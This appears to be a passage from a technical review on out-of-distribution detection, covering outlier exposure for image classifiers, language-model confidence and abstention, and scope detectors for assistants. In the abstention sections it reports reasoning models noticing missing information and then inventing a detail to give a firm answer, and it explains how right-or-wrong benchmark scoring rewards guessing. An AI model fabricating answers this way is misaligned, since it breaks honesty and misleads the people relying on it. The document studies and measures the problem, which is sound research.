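| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA removed the overconfidence on noise completely, but a small change to the noise brought almost all of it back. ACET prevented overconfidence on the altered noise too. Both methods greatly reduced overconfidence on images of house numbers but didn't affect confidence on images of classrooms or images from CIFAR-100, none of which were in the training data. Neither method reduced accuracy on familiar images.

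How much noise training lowers a classifier's confidence on photographs depends on what it was trained to classify. ACET cut mean confidence on the same classroom photographs from 72% to 15% for a classifier trained on house numbers, but only from 73% to 44% for one trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs have little in common with house numbers, so the network can learn to be uncertain about them without becoming uncertain about its own classes. Photographs of other things do share edges, textures and shapes with the CIFAR-10 classes, and Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the images have a similar structure. Similarly, for a classifier of handwritten digits, ACET cut confidence on pictures of clothes from 65% to 24%, but on handwritten letters only from 82% to 75%.

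ReLU networks still become overconfident on inputs scaled up far enough, but ACET helped within the valid pixel range. With ACET, the share of scaled-up, clipped noise images that got more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but only to 50% for those trained on house numbers.

### Adding a "none of the above" class

One can also add a class for outliers instead of training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes. The softmax then has $K+1$ outputs, the loss on an outlier is $-\log p_{K+1}(x')$, and the detector flags an input when $p_{K+1}$ is high. This removes the closed-world assumption from the output layer. But the network learns the boundary of the extra class from examples, as it does for any other class, so an input unlike any of the training examples can fall on either side of it.

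Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they look like cups. It failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class. The researchers conclude that an extra class works only if the training outliers are very similar to the unfamiliar inputs the network sees later. They consider this unrealistic in autonomous driving, for example, because the unknown objects are different each time.

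Using only two classes of outliers is a severe test, and a larger set can work much better. When Rashid and colleagues trained an extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images, it had an FPR@95 of about 6% for CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure may still be the better choice where both methods are possible, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than those trained to spread probability evenly across the known classes when shown an outlier.

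There is also recent evidence from driving itself. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, worked with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. These networks usually treat an unknown object as background and draw no box, which leaves nothing for a confidence threshold to flag. The researchers added an extra class and made examples for it in four steps:

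1. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which gave a list of 90.
2. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint these objects into real street scenes, either on the road or in place of a car or another known object.
3. They used a second network to check each painted object, correct its box and discard failures.
4. They fine-tuned the detector on the edited scenes, with the new objects labelled as the extra class.

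On RoadObstacle, a test set of real obstacles, the detector found 474 of 557 objects and raised 471 false alarms, about one for each obstacle found. A detector without the extra class found 142 objects, even when any box around an obstacle counted as a success. The new detector did worse on RoadAnomaly, which contains pictures from the web with other viewpoints and sometimes whole flocks of sheep. It found 419 of 731 objects, with 1,222 false alarms.

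Twenty of the 90 objects on the list also appeared in the test sets, so the detector might have learned only those. Ilyas and colleagues removed them and trained again. For one detector, the average precision (a score that combines missed objects, false alarms and the fit of the boxes) dropped by at most 1.5 points. For another, it dropped by 3.6 points on one test set, but removing 20 objects that did not appear in the tests lowered it by 4.1 points. The detectors therefore recognised objects they had not been trained on, and the variety of the list seems to have mattered more than the overlap.

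This result is evidence against the general claim that an extra class can't work, but it fits the reasoning behind that claim fairly well. Li, Lu and colleagues say that the examples in the extra class have to share some structure. A penguin and a lamp look nothing alike, but on a road both are compact objects outside the known classes, and obstacles on a road vary far less than arbitrary images do.

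### The cost for familiar things in an unfamiliar style

Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on familiar classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using the same 597 ImageNet classes as OpenOOD. They tested both versions on images of familiar classes with a covariate shift: CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, and new pictures from STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than ten points. They attribute the drop to the classifier learning to be uncertain over a large set of inputs that includes the shifted images.

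The choice of outliers may have made this worse. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 also come from ImageNet, so a network that had learned to treat the ImageNet style as a sign of the unknown would be uncertain about an ImageNet picture of a dog. But that can't explain any loss on the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

Training on outliers seems to have little effect on accuracy on ordinary test images. Li, Lu and colleagues describe a significant loss there too, but Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 5.2% to 5.3% with fine-tuning, but fell to 4.3% when they included the outliers from the start of training. Testing only on ordinary images could therefore miss the damage entirely. Someone who wants the classifier to recognise blurred dogs should test it on blurred dogs after adding the outliers.

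### Making outliers instead of collecting them

Suitable outliers aren't always available. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that they can be rare, specific to a field or expensive to collect. Researchers have tried to generate them instead, but early attempts did poorly. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network that produced images near the classifier's decision boundary. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

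Later methods generate feature vectors instead of images. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), from 2022, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, samples from its low-probability regions, and trains the classifier to give these samples different energy scores from real ones. The virtual outliers made almost no difference in OpenOOD, where VOS's near-OOD AUROC was within 0.2 points of the plain energy score's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

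Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that real features don't follow Gaussian distributions and that VOS often puts its outliers in unhelpful places. Their method, GCOS, starts from the mean features $\mu$ of a class and moves a distance $\alpha$ in a direction $v$ along which familiar features hardly vary:

$$h_{\text{outlier}} = \mu + \alpha v$$

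They choose $\alpha$ so that the outlier's squared Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the squared distances for held-out familiar images. Suppose these percentiles are 9 and 16, and the variance in direction $v$ is 0.04. The outlier's squared distance is $\alpha^2/0.04$, so $\alpha$ must be between 0.6 and 0.8. A smaller step would produce something that looks familiar, and a much larger one would produce an outlier so easy to recognize that the network would learn little from it.

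They tested GCOS on unfamiliar images from the same field as the familiar ones, such as new breeds of dog, defective versions of industrial products, and eye diseases other than the one the classifier grades. All three columns use the energy score:

| Unfamiliar images | No outliers | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other dog breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Defective products | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
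| Other eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |

VOS did much worse on defective products than using no outliers, so badly placed outliers can hurt. The three methods' false positive rates on the products are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the test set was very small and that GCOS's 0.7-point lead there means little. GCOS's gain on eye diseases is larger, but its FPR@95 was still 73%.

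Outliers made from familiar features can teach the classifier to draw tighter boundaries around its known classes, but they contain no information about what an unknown class, such as foxes, looks like. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs the features of cats. If the classifier similarly gives foxes the features of dogs, a fox will fall inside even a tight boundary around the dog class.

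Image generators can add outside information, because they have learned from pictures of far more things than the classifier has. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes familiar features close to the boundary between two classes, pushes them across it, and uses a diffusion model to turn the results into training images. The paper reports an average FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 almost 30 points lower than the best earlier method. *GOOD* (2025) steers the diffusion model directly towards unfamiliar images. But a generator can also produce the wrong thing, and an image just across the boundary from "cat" to "dog" may show a dog. In the street scenes, Stable Diffusion often painted another car where it should have replaced one. Ilyas and colleagues found 1,307 such cases, and correcting them raised the detector's average precision on real cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

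### Choosing the outliers

The variety of the training outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and the area under its precision-recall curve was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively, so adding classes beyond 30 hardly helped. With Tiny Images as the source, 50,000 pictures worked almost as well as the full collection. Using familiar photographs with added noise as outliers did not work, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

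The outliers should also be hard to tell from the familiar data by superficial signs. For their text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues had to clean up the Wikipedia sentences to make them more like the familiar text. Without this step, the network could reduce the loss by using easy cues, and it became a weaker detector. However, when they gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier, it improved on the hardest test images but got slightly worse at detecting noise.

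A sensible set of training outliers for the cat-and-dog classifier would therefore include foxes and wolves as well as airplanes and noise, with the animals and objects photographed in the same way as the pets. A classifier trained with this set would probably flag most foxes as unknown, and perhaps jackals. It can't be relied on to flag an animal that nobody thought of and that looks more like a cat than like any of the outliers. Testing it on more foxes and airplanes won't reveal this weakness. To estimate how the classifier will handle new kinds of input, its owner has to leave whole categories out of the training outliers and test on those, preferably choosing categories that are close to the known classes and come from a different source.

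## Are language models confident about questions they cannot answer?

Language models are often confident about questions they can't answer, but their confidence depends on why they can't. A model usually assigns lower probabilities to its answer when it lacks a fact than when it knows it, even if the text sounds certain. These probabilities hardly change when the question rests on a false assumption. The model's internal activations often give a clearer signal of whether it can answer, and training can make it say "I don't know" more often, but both work less well on new kinds of question.

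### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

A fox is clearly out-of-distribution for the cat-and-dog classifier because the classifier has a short list of classes. A language model trained on much of the web has no such list, and almost any question in ordinary English resembles something in its training data, including most questions it can't answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests an exception, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be unusual enough to mislead some models.

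Language models cannot answer some questions because they haven't learned the relevant facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked when the basketball player LeBron James was born, and asked the same question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The same problem arises with real people whose birthdays appear in the training data once or never.

Other questions have no answer, or can't be answered from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A larger model or a web search might supply a birthday the model doesn't know, but not the dog's weight. People often ask such questions online, so they need not be out-of-distribution.

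A model can also receive requests that it could answer well but that fall outside the purpose of the system it runs in. Its confidence in the answer is of little use for identifying these requests, which a scope detector is meant to catch.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability of the words in it. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%, their product gives the whole answer a probability of 68%. Longer answers tend to have lower products even when each token is just as likely, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which is equivalent to 88% per token here.

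The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on how the answer is worded. A model may put nearly all its probability on George Washington as the first US president, but split it between "Washington" and "George Washington". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) avoided this by listing the possible answers with letters, so that each one corresponds to a single token.

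Another measure of confidence is agreement among sampled answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A method called *semantic entropy* groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups, so differences in wording don't count as disagreement. But agreement can't expose an error that the model makes consistently, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

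The model can also output a confidence level with its answer, but this *stated confidence* is often too high, as it was for Qwen2-VL on very dark images. A variant called *P(True)* prompts the model to classify a proposed answer as true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

The last option is to train a predictor of correctness on questions for which someone has already checked the model's answers. The predictor can be a small classifier, often called a *probe*, that reads the model's activations, or an extra output added to the model. Unlike the other measures, it needs labelled examples, so it may fail on questions that differ from those examples.

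### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues built such a predictor in 2022, using language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They called its output *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer. They trained it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in three steps:

1. They had the model answer each question 30 times and counted the correct answers.
2. They turned the counts into labels. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
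3. They added an output that gives a single probability at the end of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the labels.

The predictor's only input is the question, so it can give a warning before the model writes anything. The table shows the AUROC for separating questions that the largest model usually answered correctly from the rest. The second column gives results for a predictor trained on the first four tasks together.

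| Task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 62.4% | 75.2% |

The predictor trained only on trivia did well on arithmetic, but not much better than guessing on story completion and word problems. Broader training also helped on the word problems, which neither version of the predictor had seen in training.

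Calibration carried over to new tasks less well than ranking. The trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident on them, and on story completion it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Training on all four tasks fixed this for those tasks but made the predictor overconfident on the word problems. A threshold chosen on trivia would therefore reject far too much on story completion and might accept too much on another task.

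Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They trained predictors for two models with the same design but different pretraining data, then looked at the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 46% to 48% on the questions that only it got right, and about 41% on those that only the other got right. So the predictor picks up something specific to the model, but the difference is small, and general difficulty probably explains much of its success.

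The predictor responded sensibly to new information. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training data had contained only questions without accompanying text.

An early result suggested that language models have trouble with unanswerable questions. The largest models tested were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made their accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

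### How often do models decline unanswerable questions?

AbstentionBench tests whether language models abstain when they cannot answer a question. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, which cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intentions. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A response counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

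The main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of famous unknowns to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model did best on every set. Size made almost no difference among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

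Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell on maths and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. Letting the models reason for longer generally raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning often included a note that something was missing, followed by a made-up detail and a firm answer.

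The developers of Tülu 3, a family of language models, released a copy after each stage of training. In tests of these copies, imitating good responses and learning from human preferences both tended to improve abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found more direct evidence that reasoning models detect flaws in problems but don't act on them. They gave five reasoning models maths problems with missing or contradictory conditions, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. On the rest, they either invented the missing condition or kept reasoning without reaching an answer until they ran out of tokens.

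When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem had no answer, the models often gave the correct explanation. A probe on the activations distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, in most cases with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning, though some of that accuracy may come from traces that the editing left in the problems' wording. Still, a method that monitors the probe's signal and prompts the model to abstain raised abstention to between 61% and 78%, and lowered accuracy on solvable problems by at most 2.5 points.

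### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A system that abstains whenever confidence is low treats a missing fact and a faulty question as the same problem. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a single score can cover both. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. Wagner recorded the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict whether it was answerable. These are the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units:

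| Question | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong answers or unanswerable questions, which score about the same. The answerability score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, whether or not the model answers correctly. The other four models showed much the same pattern. A confidence threshold could therefore reject many unanswerable questions, but the system couldn't use it to decide whether to look up a fact or point out a mistake in the question.

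The models had low accuracy, and confidence might reveal this kind of unanswerable question better in a stronger model. Gemma got only 28% of the answerable questions right, so its average confidence over all answerable questions was about 0.05, barely above the −0.05 for unanswerable ones. If it had got 90% right, and its average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers had each stayed the same, the overall average would have been 0.67.

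The results are more worrying on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unanswerable questions in SelfAware and false premises in CREPE, with the range over the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence (trained classifier) | 54–67% | 50–58% |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 61–88% | 54–66% |
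| The words of the question alone | 87% | 59% |
| Probe on the activations | 97–99% | 69–73% |

On CREPE, answer confidence was almost no help in identifying questions with false premises. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound helped only a little, with an AUROC of at most 67%. Qwen2.5-7B gave questions with sound premises an average score of 0.93 and those with false premises 0.84.

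The probe's near-perfect result on SelfAware is less informative than it seems, because a simple classifier given only the words of the question reached 87%. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and are worded differently. On CREPE, where both kinds come from the same forum, the probe fell to about 70%. That still beats every measure based on the model's output, and a probe trained on SelfAware did almost as well on CREPE, at 65% to 70%. The activations therefore contain a general but moderate signal of answerability.

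Telling a model to check for false premises doesn't solve the problem if the model can't recognise them. When Wagner gave a model this instruction, it challenged both sound and false premises, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when a probe flagged the question tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

Using separate thresholds for the two problems also helped. Wagner set one limit on how often the system answers unanswerable questions and another on how often its answers to the rest are wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, a system with two thresholds could meet both limits and still give 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% for a system with a single confidence threshold.

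Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models use confidence to decide when to abstain, which makes this weakness matter more. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered multiple-choice questions first without the option to abstain and then with it. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also shifted the activations slightly along the direction that distinguishes confident from unconfident trials. Increasing confidence reduced abstention, and decreasing it had the opposite effect.

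All the questions in that study had answers, so the result concerns facts the model doesn't know. Together with Wagner's result, it suggests that models answer questions with false premises so readily because they abstain when their confidence is low, and a false premise doesn't lower it.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to both stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to reproduce the statistics of its training text. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability. It is then perfectly calibrated, since each date gets about 0.3% and has about a 0.3% chance of being right. But whichever date it writes is almost certainly wrong, and the reader sees only the date, not its low probability.

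"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proves a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If the model is calibrated in a fairly weak sense, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this because the model would then match its training text less closely.

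Later training could correct this, but the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 8 of them right. The guesser scores 68 against 60, despite giving 32 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

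They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the question. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Since abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 30% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
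|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With $t = 0.5$, the guesser in the earlier example would score 36 and the abstainer 60.

The drop in abstention during Tülu's last training stage fits this explanation, because that stage rewarded correct answers and gave no credit for abstaining. But better incentives only help a model that can tell how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% sure of its answer to a question with a false premise would still answer under the incentives in every row of the table.

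### Features that mark a name as familiar

Ferrando and colleagues looked inside models for a signal of whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. They had Gemma 2 complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, as Shin and Kim did with image classifiers, to look for directions in the activations that respond to one group and not the other.

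They found such directions in the middle layers, and the same ones worked for all four kinds of name. One became active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*, so the model could detect an unfamiliar name that differed only slightly from a famous one.

To test whether these directions affect what the model does, they added them to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. When they removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights, refusals dropped sharply. The additions were about twice as large as the activations, a drastic change, but they also added random directions of the same size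 as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and, according to VentureBeat, found "default" circuits that make the model decline to answer. Features that respond to familiar things inhibit those circuits. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, these features can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up an answer.

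This would explain why models invent facts about somewhat well-known people. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. His name may well have been familiar to them even though the correct title wasn't.

In one of Wagner's results, Gemma's answer confidence separated unanswerable questions about invented countries from ordinary questions with an AUROC of 90%, because the strange names lowered the model's confidence. A question with a false premise usually concerns familiar things, so it has no strange names to produce this effect.

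### Does abstention training carry over to new questions?

Abstention training carries over partly to new sets of questions. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B, using a scoring rule equivalent to the one Kalai and colleagues propose. A correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and abstaining scores zero. They trained a separate *selector* to estimate the probability that the model's answer to a trivia question was right, and showed the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold $t$. They compared the selector with a filter based on the original model's P(True). Both methods were calibrated on TriviaQA and applied unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The table shows the average results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

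| Test set | Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | P(True) filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer more questions with fewer mistakes. On NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter, but the system would have scored higher by never answering anything. At the threshold of 0.65, for example, only 54% of its NQ-Open answers were right.

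The selector's ranking was more reliable than its calibration, as with Kadavath and colleagues' predictor. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on NQ-Open was 79%, compared with 65% for P(True). Strict grading explains part of the selector's poor score. The grading program accepted only answers that matched a reference, and a partial review found that it had marked some valid answers wrong. Correcting those grades raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

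Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining, but the changes they tried produced no consistent gains. One difficulty they point to is that the training compares each sampled response with the average of the others. If all eight samples for a question are answers, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The comparison stays the same, so training does not push the model any further towards abstaining.

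Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, ran into the opposite problem. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and found that standard training could produce a model that always abstained. Once a model almost never answers, it has almost no successes to learn from. Their method instead maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c \log(1 - p_E)$$

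where $p_S$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_E$ the probability of a wrong one. The first term falls without limit as correct answers disappear, which keeps pushing the model to attempt the problems it can solve.

Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems, using prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious prompt cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of the total. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

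They then tested the model on AbstentionBench, whose questions about history, medicine, geography and morals are very different from its training problems. Its average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate, rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic prompt to 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.59. This is encouraging because the model had learned to abstain from problems that were too hard for it, and it also declined more questions that had no answer.

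The average F1 score doesn't show how many answerable questions the cautious model refused, though. If half of a dataset's questions call for abstention, a model that abstains on every question scores 0.67. Some of the gain may also come from the prompt's cautious wording, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a suitable system prompt increases abstention even without further training.

The two October studies and Wagner tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters. AbstentionBench and Kumaran and colleagues included larger models, but only ones from 2024 and 2025. So none of this work gives calibration or abstention figures for the strongest models of late 2026. The older results are a poor basis for guessing those figures, because changes in training made a large difference in AbstentionBench, while size made little.

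A score that ranks questions well may be worth keeping when a deployed model faces a new kind of question, but its threshold needs to be rechecked on labelled examples of that kind. Those examples should include questions with false premises and questions with missing details as well as hard factual ones, because a threshold that works for the hard questions may let through nearly all of the faulty ones.

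## How well do learned scope detectors for language models work?

Learned scope detectors catch most requests that are clearly unrelated to an assistant's purpose, but they miss many that resemble its ordinary work. Their performance depends heavily on their training examples, and detectors that catch the most unwanted requests can also refuse many legitimate ones. Written instructions on what to decline worked poorly for most of the open models researchers tested in 2024 and 2025. Some commercial models from 2025 followed such instructions much better, even when the wording of a request hid what the user was asking for.

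### What a scope detector has to decide

A bank's assistant for questions about accounts and cards should accept a request to move $100 out of savings and decline a request for a poem or a Python program. The scope detector that makes this decision may be a separate classifier or the language model itself. It can mistakenly accept an out-of-scope request or refuse an in-scope one. A detector that refuses everything never makes the first mistake, so both error rates are needed to judge how well a detector works.

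*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) treats scope detection as out-of-distribution detection, where the in-distribution inputs are requests that fit the assistant's purpose. This distribution differs from the underlying model's training data, which included many poems and programs. A request can be out of scope for the assistant even if the model was trained on a lot of similar text.

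This makes the model's confidence in its answer a poor guide to scope. If a customer asks for the capital of France, the model will give "Paris" a probability close to 100%, whether or not the bank wants it to answer. Its confidence on a question about boiling eggs would be about the same in the bank's assistant as in a cooking assistant, although the question is in scope only for the latter. A threshold on confidence would tend to reject difficult banking questions and accept easy trivia. The answerability signal that Wagner found in models' activations doesn't help either, because most out-of-scope questions are answerable.

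Confidence is more useful when it is about whether a request is in scope. A classifier can sort requests into the services the bank offers, and low confidence in every service suggests that the request fits none of them. This is again the MSP baseline, which researchers tested on requests to assistants well before today's language models.

### Early tests with fixed lists of requests

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150. It covers 150 *intents*, or kinds of request, in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking, with 100 training examples of each intent. Another 1,200 requests fit none of the intents. Crowd workers wrote all the requests in the same style, and some out-of-scope requests are very close to supported ones. For example, sending a text to Mom is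 in scope, but creating a contact labelled "mom" is not.

They tried three methods with several classifiers. These are the results for BERT, a pretrained transformer that was the most accurate on in-scope requests:

| Method | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
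| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate yes-or-no classifier first | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| The same, with Wikipedia sentences added | 250 + 14,750 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

No method caught more than 66% of out-of-scope requests with any classifier. Extra out-of-scope training examples helped when they resembled the test requests, but thousands of Wikipedia sentences helped only some weaker classifiers and not BERT. A classifier can probably recognise encyclopaedia sentences by style alone, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues also had with outlier exposure.

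Two years later, *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto et al., 2021) introduced two datasets for testing models on requests that belong to a supported domain but match no supported intent. Pretrained transformers did poorly on these requests, especially when the intents were fine-grained and had few training examples. This is the text version of the near-OOD problem in images.

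Current language models do better on CLINC150. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (August 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude, which received the list of intents in its prompt, with RoBERTa, a BERT variant that was fine-tuned on the training examples. Claude flagged 85.6% of out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa flagged 58.1%. Their F1 scores, which combine this recall rate with the share of flags that were correct, were 85.0% and 73.0%.

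These figures imply that 84% of Claude's flags were correct, compared with 98% of RoBERTa's. On the standard test set, with 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, Claude would wrongly flag about 160 in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 10. So part of Claude's advantage comes from flagging more readily, and a different threshold would probably have narrowed the gap. Claude can also adapt to a new list of intents, an advantage that is harder to match. When the researchers switched to an application with different intents, RoBERTa scored 0% because it can only output the labels it learned. Given the new list, Claude scored about 94%, as it had on the first application.

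### Comparing instructions, fine-tuning and probes

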